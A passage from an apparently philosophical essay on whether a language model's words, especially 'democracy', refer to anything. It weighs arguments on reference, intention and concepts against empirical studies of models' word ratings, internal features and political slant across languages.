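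Jerry Fodor thought that the appeal to overlap was circular. To say that two people's concepts of democracy share eight features out of ten, we have to assume that a feature such as "free elections" is the same for both people, and overlap was supposed to let us avoid assuming that kind of sameness. Marti and colleagues face a version of this problem, since they grant that people who disagreed about whether Donald Trump is interesting may have meant different things by "interesting". An internalist can reply that some basic concepts are the same in everyone, perhaps because they are inborn, but would then have to show that people can build "free elections" out of them.

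Overlap also cannot settle who is right when two concepts differ. The official of the one-party state may have a concept that only partly overlaps with the journalists', but that does not make his claim false. Externalists can still call it false, like the remark Burge's patient makes about his thigh. They can appeal to biologists' usage to settle which birds "finch" covers, however much people's ideas of finches differ, but for "democracy" they have to rely on the features that the community as a whole treats as decisive. Chu and colleagues' results provide some evidence that there are such features, but they do not show exactly where the word stops applying.

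Two people could each have a definite but different concept of democracy, so differences between people do not by themselves make anyone's words indeterminate. Better evidence of indeterminacy comes from people who change their own answers. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people to sort things into everyday categories, then asked them again weeks later. People were consistent about clear cases but often changed their minds about borderline ones. The same is probably true of "democracy". Most speakers would consistently say that Norway is a democracy and North Korea is not, but might give different answers on different days about a state that jails candidates.

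So it would be unreasonable to deny that a machine's word "democracy" has definite content merely because the word doesn't settle whether that state is a democracy, or because another machine would classify the state differently, since people who use the word don't meet that standard either. Number words are a harder test, because people agree about whether 28 is a perfect number no matter how differently they think about numbers.

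## Whether a language model's words inherit what human words refer to

City dwellers who cannot recognise an elm can still refer to elms, because they inherit the word from people who can recognise them. If a language model can inherit words in a similar way, its word "democracy" could be as definite as it is in the human writing the model learned from, but no more definite.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue for this possibility with a name. At a picnic, somebody notices that ants have left a trail in the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article that consisted of this one claim, and the claim is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has said something false about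 Peano. The ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reason from this case to language models in four steps:

1. Luke has no true beliefs of any substance about Peano, has never met him and could not tell him from Gödel. So people can refer to someone without such beliefs, experiences or abilities.
2. Luke differs from the ants in that he belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano.
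3. A language model learns from text that members of this community wrote. What it receives are words that people have used to refer to things, not bare shapes.
4. So if the model belongs to the community too, "Peano" in its output refers to Peano, although it has never had contact with anything but text.

They say the central question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they do not claim to have answered it. In the model's favour, it converses much as people do. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that he had joined the community and could refer to Peano. If so, isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy wants to get out, so the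 example does not show that a system without wants or intentions could join.

The best-known example on the other side is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's, described in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never come across a coconut, and many people feel that its word "coconut" means nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that the octopus's ignorance is no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's. Luke does know that Peano is a person, though, and someone might say that a speaker must be able to draw at least a few such inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this may be necessary,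 but they don't think it would count against language models, which are good at learning how words are connected.

### Baggio and Murphy's answer

Baggio and Murphy answer that the argument applies at most to names and to words for kinds, such as "water". It does not cover "democracy" or "love", which they trace back to concepts. It also excludes "here", "now" and "us", which depend on who is speaking and where, since a chatbot is not in any place that "here" could refer to.

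Baggio and Murphy also deny that a shared history is enough for reference, even with names. In their view, people can refer because their grammar works together with systems for concepts, reasoning and understanding other people, and because they have intentions and a place in the world, whereas language models lack these systems. They compare the models to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games whose voice comes from recordings of a man who died long ago. The voice makes Codsworth seem to belong to a community of speakers, but the robot only rearranges samples of speech.

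They still want people to be able to check what chatbots write, so they offer a fallback. Suppose an AI system summarises scientific articles about electrons. On their view, the system cannot refer to electrons, but its text can still be about electrons, because the same sentences would be about electrons if a person had written them. Readers can then judge whether the summary is true.

This test is too generous. If a person had written the sentence in the sand, it would have been about Peano, so the test implies that the ants' trail is about Peano too. Baggio and Murphy cannot want this result, since they think that a model trained only on photographs of ant trails would be of no philosophical interest, however fluent it became. If they added that the text must have come from human writing in the right way, the history of the words would matter again, as Mandelkern and Linzen say it does.

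### Can a model inherit a concept as an anchor?

Even if Baggio and Murphy are right that human uses of abstract words such as "democracy" trace back to concepts, that does not by itself prevent a language model from inheriting the words' content. The newspapers, textbooks and speeches in a model's training text contain such uses. If the history of the name "Peano" can reach a model through that text, so can the history of "democracy", even though the first began with a man in Turin and the second with something in people's heads.

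To deny that a language model's words inherit what human words refer to, an internalist has to add that a word whose anchor is a concept has content only when its user also has that concept. This fits Pietroski's account, in which a word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from memory, so a system with no concepts would have nothing to fetch. But Pietroski developed his account for human languages, and an externalist can accept that people use words this way without accepting that this is the only way words can have content.

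The added claim needs its own support. Baggio and Murphy cite Cohnitz and Haukioja's argument that a word's reference depends on the speaker's own psychological states. The argument is good, but these states are dispositions to use and correct words, which even their Martian could have. A chatbot that stops calling a government a democracy when a user shows that it faked its election results at least behaves as if it had one of these dispositions. An internalist could deny that the chatbot's behaviour comes from a psychological state, but Cohnitz and Haukioja's argument does not show that the state must belong to a human kind of mind.

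People can also pass on content that they do not grasp themselves. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she does not know whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. If she reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, the original speaker's meaning determines what she has reported. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, who are sceptical about language models, give this example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They think such uses are rare, but even one shows that a user need not have the concept that gives the word its content.

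A better argument for the internalist is that people's concepts differ. All the histories of "Peano" lead back to one man. If the histories of "democracy" lead back to concepts, and everyone's concept is a little different, a model that learns from millions of writers inherits no single referent. This makes inheritance harder for "democracy" than for "Peano". But children also learn the word from many people with different concepts. The internalist will say that each child builds their own concept from what they hear. The question is then whether training builds anything comparable in a model. That is partly an experimental question, and Baggio and Murphy cite no experiments that settle it.

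A realist about democracy avoids this difficulty by holding that the word's causal history leads back to governments and that the community's shared criteria determine which ones count. On this view, a model could inherit "democracy" as it inherits "water". Similarly, the concept of love may draw on bodily feelings that a model does not have, but the word "love" refers to an attachment between people, not to the concept. A model could write about that attachment without feeling it, just as a person blind from birth can talk about red. "Mathematics", as the name of a discipline, leads back to things people did, so it can pass to a model too. Number words have no causal history that leads back to numbers, so neither a model nor a child can inherit one.

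### Whether taking over a word requires an intention

Ostertag thinks that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out Kripke's condition that each new speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. He points out that Kripke avoided describing the links between speakers in purely causal terms. So the right causal route from earlier speakers to a model is not enough to make the model's words refer, just as causal links alone do not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag concludes that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

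Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated part of this. They argue that the intention needed for reference cannot be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. At most, speakers must intend to use a word as their community does, and even this intention can't be an explicit thought, since small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. Perhaps reference requires an implicit intention that Luke has and ants lack. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, and they warn against requiring more of a machine than of a child.

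Koch takes the harder route of assuming that models have no mental states. People say "Obama" almost automatically, without any particular intention to use it as others do, so Koch thinks that a name someone has learned keeps its reference as long as the person does not decide to use it differently. When someone first takes up a name, however, something has to connect the person's future uses with other people's past ones. An intention makes this connection in people, and Koch argues that training makes it in a model, because developers build the model to use words as the writers of its training text used them. Kripke required this intention to exclude cases like someone hearing "Napoleon" and giving the name to an aardvark, and Koch thinks that training excludes them too.

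Koch is right that people do not need a new intention each time they use a word, but training does not guarantee that a model will use "Napoleon" to refer to the emperor. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is the name of their pet aardvark, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark until the conversation ends. Koch can reply that the user's instruction changed the reference, so the model still follows human usage. That seems reasonable, but it means that training alone does not determine what a model's words refer to.

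Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words as lists of numbers based on statistics, which does not seem to be how people learn words. People also use words to describe a beach ball they can see, to apologise and to warn, and Koch does not claim that models can do these things. These differences are real, but Koch's argument only requires that the words refer to the same things. For example, a blind person can use "red" to refer to red without being able to look at a ball and describe it as red.

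Green has a stronger objection to the idea that, to refer to what a name refers to, a speaker only needs to have no contrary intention. If a woman who had just been talking about "Barack Obama" sincerely said that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to Obama, even though she had never decided to use the name differently. Koch requires more than the lack of a contrary intention when someone first learns a name, so the objection damages only his account of later uses.

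Green's own argument relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between several things people do when they speak, and does not depend on names. The most basic of these, after merely making sounds, is the phatic act, which is uttering words as words that belong to a certain vocabulary and follow a certain grammar. Green can utter the Swahili sentence *Mbwa anabweka* without knowing what it means, as long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. He has then used a word that refers to dogs, and the sentence, which means that the dog barks, may be true. If dust on a countertop happened to settle in the same shape, it would not form words.

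Performing a phatic act requires sensitivity to grammar, and there is good evidence that language models have it. Green concludes that the models produce real words with their usual meanings, whether or not they understand the words or intend anything by them. This argument has the advantage of also covering "and", "some" and "democracy", which need not have been introduced by an act of naming.

But sensitivity to grammar does not determine which language a sentence belongs to. A community could have a language with the same spelling and grammar as English but in which "democracy" means monarchy and "monarchy" means democracy. A model could be equally sensitive to the grammar of both languages. The obvious reason to count its sentences as English is that it learned from people who wrote English. So Green does not need an act of naming, but he still needs the history of the words. He also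 assumes that English words have standard meanings for a model to use, which internalists such as Chomsky deny.

### The case that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no amount of history can replace intentions. In another of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees what it is and thinks she means the equipment, which would make her remark true. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means on this occasion, even though all her listeners understand it differently.

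The meaning of many words depends on the speaker in a similar way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any set of sounds or marks could have endlessly many interpretations, and convention determines which one a community uses. To use a word with its conventional meaning, a speaker has to latch on to the right conventions, but does not have to think about them explicitly. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the mammal because her concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat".

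They give several reasons why a language model has no implicit intentions of this kind:

- Its tokens are frequent strings of letters, which need not be units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" receives the same list of numbers whichever bat the writer meant.
- The same type of network can process images, brain scans or proteins, and nothing in it marks the data as language.
- Training rewards it only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict them.

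So when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, there is no fact about what its word "bat" means. Readers give the answer what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an ersatz meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Readers can learn true things this way, but they supply the meaning themselves.

The argument about "bat" overlooks most of what happens inside a model. The word starts with the same list of numbers each time, but the model then adjusts the list using the surrounding words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes how this produces representations that depend on context, so "bat" is represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If a representation that the model uses in sentences about the mammal leads it to write "bat", that representation meets part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an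 implicit intention. They can still object that the representation tracks only which words occur together and has nothing to do with mammals. That is a better objection, but it is no longer about ambiguity. It returns to the original question of whether a representation formed from human text can be about what the text is about.

### Copies, new sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a view they call bibliotechnism, which draws on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models are technologies for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses, and are not agents. Their words have derivative meaning, which comes from the words of people who had beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald support this with the example of a photocopier, which has no intentions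 but can produce a copy of a book that is as meaningful as the original.

The difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like the trail in the sand. Another program replaces the name in a sentence that a person wrote with a different name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

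They think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. A sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, such as one about serving fighter hair into blackmail, so the model must also be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. A model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. If they are right, a model's sentence about democracy can be meaningful even if nobody has written it before and the model has no intentions.

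Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* text with the same statistics would have learned the same thing. But English\* text would be intelligible to its speakers, so the example changes what the text means but leaves it intelligible. A photocopier would also make identical copies of identical-looking pages in English and English\*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so they cannot deny that a model's output is meaningful merely because the model would have produced the same marks if the originals had meant something else. Their stronger point is that a model rearranges text, whereas a photocopier leaves it unchanged. Meaning may not survive every rearrangement,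 but it seems to survive in the sentence about Obama.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that derivative meaning explains every case. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model can't have inherited its reference.

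They consider whether some human's intention could supply the reference and find problems with each candidate:

- **The people who rate a model's answers in training.** Models that have not had this training would probably manage the task as well.
- **The model's creators.** They might have built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
- **The user.** The same prompt could come from a program that generates prompts at random.
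- **The reader.** Readers can also interpret words that the wind has drawn in sand, and those words mean nothing.

The simplest explanation, they suggest, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. So for anyone who gives this theory some credence, the example is some evidence that language models have intentions.

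The Robespierre case, at least, has a simpler explanation. A description can give a name its reference, as Le Verrier's description could have done for "Neptune". The passage about Marion Starlight describes its subject in words like "French Revolution", whose reference the model could have inherited, and only Robespierre fits the description well. Similarly, if a model coined "jailocracy" for states that jail opposition candidates before elections, the new word could get its content from "state", "jail" and "election". This does not fully answer Lederman and Mahowald, because something still has to make the passage count as introducing a name, and in people an intention does that. But models did not coin "democracy", so the problem of new names does not affect whether they inherit its reference.

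### A standard for getting things wrong

The authors of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, ask when a model's internal states are about the world, and not just when its words are. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential grounding, which connects a representation to things in the world
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to representations from perception and movement
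- relational grounding, which connects it to other words
- communicative grounding, in which speakers make sure that they understand each other
- epistemic grounding, which connects words to a store of facts

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. In their view, a model does not need cameras or a body to have states that are about the world, and having them would not be enough, since stored images need grounding as much as words do.

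Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models have the right causal and historical relations to the world, especially models trained further with human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. As Lederman and Mahowald explain the argument, a state can be about the world only if it can be right or wrong by some standard, and raters who prefer true answers supply that standard. Lederman and Mahowald object that models seem to write meaningful text even before this training.

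That is a good objection to the claim that a model's *words* need human feedback to have meaning, but it is less effective against a claim about internal states. Before human feedback, a model that continues a conspiracy theorist's essay with a falsehood has predicted the text well, so it has made no mistake by the standard of its training. After feedback that rewards truth, the same falsehood is a mistake by that standard. But raters also reward answers for being polite or pleasing. They can also supply a definite standard for "democracy" only where they agree. Presumably nearly all would mark down an answer that called North Korea a democracy, but they might disagree about a state that jails the leading opposition candidates. A company could instruct all its raters to treat such states as undemocratic, which would make the model's use of the word more definite than most people's.

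### Can a model's sentence about democracy be false?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about North Korea, and it answers, "This country is a democracy." The user's question identifies the country, so the answer is true or false if "democracy" has content in the chatbot's output. The table gives each position's verdict on "democracy" and the other three words. Most of these philosophers discuss mainly names, so many entries for the abstract words are inferred from their arguments. "Mathematics" here names the discipline.

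| Position | "Peano" | "democracy" | "love" | "mathematics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Refers if the model belongs to the community | Refers on the same condition, if the human word has a referent | As for "democracy" | As for "democracy" |
| Baggio and Murphy | Does not refer, but the text can be about Peano | Does not refer; human uses trace back to concepts | As for "democracy" | As for "democracy" |
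| Ostertag | Refers only if models can intend to follow others' use, or if reference does not require this | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |
| Koch | Refers | Refers if it is a paradigm term, which is doubtful | Left open | Left open |
| Green | Refers | Has its usual meaning | Has its usual meaning | Has its usual meaning |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless |
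| Lederman and Mahowald | Inherits its reference | Inherits its reference | Inherits its reference | Inherits its reference |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer, especially after human feedback | Can refer where raters apply a common standard | Can refer, though the model has no body | Can refer |

If a model's words inherit the reference of human words, the chatbot's answer is false in the same way as Luke's message. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, it is neither true nor false, although a reader who takes it at face value will form a false belief. The reader should reject it either way, so the dispute makes little practical difference in clear cases.

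Baggio and Murphy worry that if machine text has no meaning of its own, its truth will depend on whichever interpretation a reader chooses. Their fallback is that a machine's summary counts as being about electrons because it would be about electrons if a person had written it, no matter which person. But on their own view people have different concepts of democracy, so the worry remains for abstract words like this one. "This country is a democracy" might be true if an official of a one-party state had written it and false if a foreign journalist had. To choose between these readings, Baggio and Murphy would have to appeal to a common use of the word, and they do not think that common use explains what words mean.

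Inheritance gives a more definite answer, because the standard is common use in the writing the model learned from, but common use does not settle every case. If it excludes states that jail the leading opposition candidates, a chatbot that calls such a state a democracy has written something false. If it leaves the case open, nobody can correct the chatbot by appealing to what "democracy" means, though they can still correct its claims about the arrests and the elections.

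## What tests of language models show about abstract words

An internalist can accept that a chatbot's use of "democracy" is connected to the word's history and still deny that the word has content when the chatbot uses it, arguing that training builds nothing like a human concept. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by giving language models tasks that psychologists first gave to people.

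### Rating thousands of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The human ratings came from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, which used 18 scales. Seven scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's inner state, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. When asked about bodily experience, a model kept answering that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience each thing.

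People's ratings differ too, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. On seven general scales, the four models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another in 16 of 28 comparisons. This was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those results came from GPT-4.

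GPT-3.5 learned only from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in its gains. When Gemini, which also learned from images, was compared with PaLM 2, the figure was 26 percent. The newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways too, so images may be only part of the explanation.

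Going by these results, a model should know how pleasant and exciting people find love, but less about how it feels in the body. GPT-4 was an exception. On the scale for inner bodily sensations, its agreement with people was only 0.11 standard deviations below the human level, compared with 1.84 for GPT-3.5. Missing bodily experience should matter little for "democracy", because the concept has little to do with the body. The word's abstractness alone would not explain this, since Xu and colleagues found that how concrete a word was had no clear overall effect on how well models agreed with people.

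Newer models match human ratings better on the senses. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. On the five scales for the senses, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.87 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.85. Models were still weak on movement, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. So part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found was probably due to the models they tested rather than to a limit on what can be learned from language.

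High scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the human ratings were public before developers trained these models. Xu and colleagues mostly found similar agreement when they checked their results against other surveys, but those surveys were public too.

Even if a model rated words exactly as people do, that would not show that its words refer to the same things as ours. People on Putnam's Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different substance, would presumably rate the word just as we do. Different ratings do not show that the words refer to different things either, since blind people can rate "red" differently from sighted people and still refer to the same colour. The ratings are better evidence about what concepts contain. They support mixed accounts, on which people learn some of a concept's content from language and some from bodily experience.

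### Listing what comes to mind

A rating task tells the model which quality to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also used a freer task, in which people had previously listed whatever an abstract word brought to mind. They gave the models English versions of 293 abstract nouns from a German study and asked for four responses to each. The instructions explained that for "sympathy", a person might list "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another model then sorted the responses into things people sense or do (such as "hug"), social responses ("friends"), inner states ("joy") and mere associations ("sun").

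The researchers then checked whether the words that drew many emotional responses from people also drew many from models, and did the same for the other three kinds of response. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average correlation, at 0.38, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The models listed more associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states.

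A second study, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result for 235 abstract words. The models' best correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. The models did better on 119 concrete words, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

The human figures make the gap look larger than it is, because they compare groups of people. One person's four responses would match a group's much less closely, and running a model ten times, as the researchers did, is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. But this does not explain why, on the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating and only 32 percent when listing. Memorised data cannot explain the low scores either, since memorising people's answers would have raised them.

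Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the emotional or social side of an abstract word when asked about it, but do not draw on it as people do when they respond freely. A model might rate love as highly emotional and then list "romance" and "marriage" where a person would list "longing". Barsalou's theory predicts this of a system that has never felt anything. But versions of the models without training as assistants were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap comes from a habit of answering in a certain style rather than a difference in concepts. Someone like Fodor, who thinks that what a word brings to mind is merely stored alongside the concept, would not count any of these results as evidence that models lack the concepts.

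### What blind people know about colour

Studies of people blind from birth test more directly whether a person needs an experience to have the concept of it. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour words much as sighted people do. In one of the earliest, from 1978, Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours were. The judgements of people blind from birth placed the colours in roughly the same circle as those of sighted people, with red near orange and far from green.

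In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. Blind adults agreed less with sighted adults about the colours of particular things, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two stop signs to be the same colour, because the colour helps drivers recognise the sign, and neither expected this of two cars. Blind people also reasoned this way about invented objects. So conversation seems to teach people more about why things have their colours than about which colours they have.

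Most of what people know about democracy is explanatory, such as why a government might want to control television stations before an election. If language can teach blind people this kind of knowledge about colour, it can presumably do the same for democracy. The evidence favours Harnad's indirect grounding and Borghi's view of words as social tools over the claim that each concept needs its own bodily experience.

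Studies of blind people do not show that a thinker could do without experience altogether. Blind people can hear, touch and move, and they learn many words by using these abilities. Harnad distinguishes a machine that can converse like a person from a robot that can also deal with objects like a person, and thinks that only the robot's words would be grounded. The studies are compatible with his view and with Chalmers's view that a mind without any senses could think about some things, because all the blind people studied had other senses.

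### Looking inside the models

Ratings and lists show only what a model writes. Researchers can also look inside the model for features, which are patterns of activity that appear when it processes a certain kind of content. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to break the model's activity into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at any moment.

Chlapanis and colleagues used this method on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. They looked for features whose activity rose and fell with people's ratings of the same words, and for most scales the best correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. One feature responded to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions and motives. For some scales, the best feature matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did, so a model may contain information that it does not use in its answers.

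Because a correlation could be a coincidence, the researchers also forced features to be highly active while the smaller model did the listing task. Forcing the social feature raised the share of social responses by 14.7 percent, and forcing the feature for inner states raised the share of inner-state responses by 9.4 percent. This suggests that the features influence what the model writes. But the features also responded to words outside their category, and the researchers studied only two models from one family. They call this part of their work exploratory. They also mention a 2026 study that found internal patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

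Researchers have also tested whether a model uses the same feature for a concept in several languages. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model wrote the word for "cold" in each language.

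This is good evidence against the idea that a model only learns which words occur together within a language. Something inside Claude links "small", "petit" and the Chinese word and helps produce the right answer, as a concept does in people. This makes it harder for Baggio and Murphy to say that language models have nothing like a conceptual system. It also strengthens the reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a model's internal representations could partly fill the role of an implicit intention.

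The result for "small" may not carry over to "democracy". English and Chinese speakers can check their use of "small" against the same objects, such as pebbles. A model might have one feature for both "democracy" and its Chinese translation, *minzhu*, even if writers in the two languages apply the words to different governments. Putnam's problem also applies to a shared feature, because its links to other features do not settle whether it is about Norway and Canada or about Canada and North Korea.

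### "Democracy" in sixteen languages

The word "democracy" might mean different things in text from different sources. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared word vectors, lists of numbers that reflect which words occur near one another, from Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. Baidu Baike had no page on the Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing put up political posters in 1978 and 1979. The vectors from the two sources linked "democracy" with different adjectives.

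The largest recent study of multilingual models measures how far their text leans for or against a topic. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 16 languages on 14 topics. The method has three steps:

1. A model writes ten passages in favour of democratic governance, ten against it and ten that are meant to be neutral, all in response to prompts in one language.
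2. A simple program learns to tell that model's favourable passages from its unfavourable ones.
3. The program places the neutral passages on a scale between the two.

If the neutral passages fall closer to the favourable ones in one language than in another, what counts as neutral in the model's output differs between the two languages. Language accounted for 11.4 percent of the variation on democracy, the highest figure for any topic, compared with 11.2 percent on gender and 2.8 percent on renewable energy. Democracy also had the widest gap between two languages of any topic.

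Changing the language made more difference than changing the model, and the pattern across languages was similar in all 11 models. But the exact wording of the prompt mattered more than either. Translation may explain some of the language effect, because the researchers used only one translation of each phrase. To test this, they swapped near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language, which moved the neutral passages by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model.

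Other studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports few differences in models' political opinions across five Western languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared Switzerland's national languages and found that language barely mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude but changed the political positions of Mistral's and Meta's models. Effects are larger when the languages differ more in their political setting. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models became more favourable to China when the questions were in Mandarin, and the average shift was about seven times the shift for Portuguese.

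Models may answer political questions differently in different languages because the training text differs. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments influence models by controlling the media that supply this text. They found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across many countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though the researchers note that this is only a correlation. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead traces geopolitical bias to the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. In that study, five of seven models moved towards China when prompted in Chinese, which could easily be chance.

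None of these results shows that a model's word for democracy refers to something different in each language. A passage hostile to democracy can be about the same form of government as an admiring one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that the differences between languages are shallow. In its tests, switching among 14 languages moved models' political positions noticeably but rarely changed their order, so a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that position than to right-wing authoritarianism. The paper concludes that models probably apply one broadly shared political map in every language.

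An externalist could accept that reference differs between languages. If speakers of two languages applied their words for democracy to different governments, a model that inherited both words should do the same. Amayuelas and colleagues found no sign that the pattern across languages followed cultural values more closely than expected by chance. But they tested for slant, and a better test of reference would ask models in each language which governments are democracies.

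### Scoring the world's governments

The experiment that comes closest to this used English only. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks experts on each country to score its politics. For example, they score media bias against the opposition from 0, where the main media cover only the official party, to 4, where they cover all parties more or less fairly. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, put 54 such questions about 171 countries to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used V-Dem's scores for 2023, which were published after the models' training data ended.

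The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Both models' scores were very close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agreed, such as Switzerland and Denmark. The models did worse on countries where the experts disagreed, and they erred in opposite directions. Overall, GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts for about 80 percent of countries, while Llama gave higher scores for 97 percent.

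GPT-4o's lower scores may mean that it has a stricter concept of democracy than Llama, or that the two models share a concept but use the scale differently, as two teachers can agree on which essays are better while one gives lower marks. V-Dem statistically adjusts its experts' scores to correct for such differences. The models may also hold different beliefs about the countries. To show that their concepts differ, researchers would have to find that the models disagreed about a government even when they agreed on all the facts about its elections, courts and newspapers.

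We should expect the models to do well on clear cases if they inherited a common standard from human writing, but also if they had picked up other people's verdicts on Switzerland without any standard of their own. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, reached 0.63, and Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that V-Dem's scores for 2023 were public before developers trained these models. All the models they compared did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, possibly because the models were partly repeating older scores, or just because they knew less about recent events.

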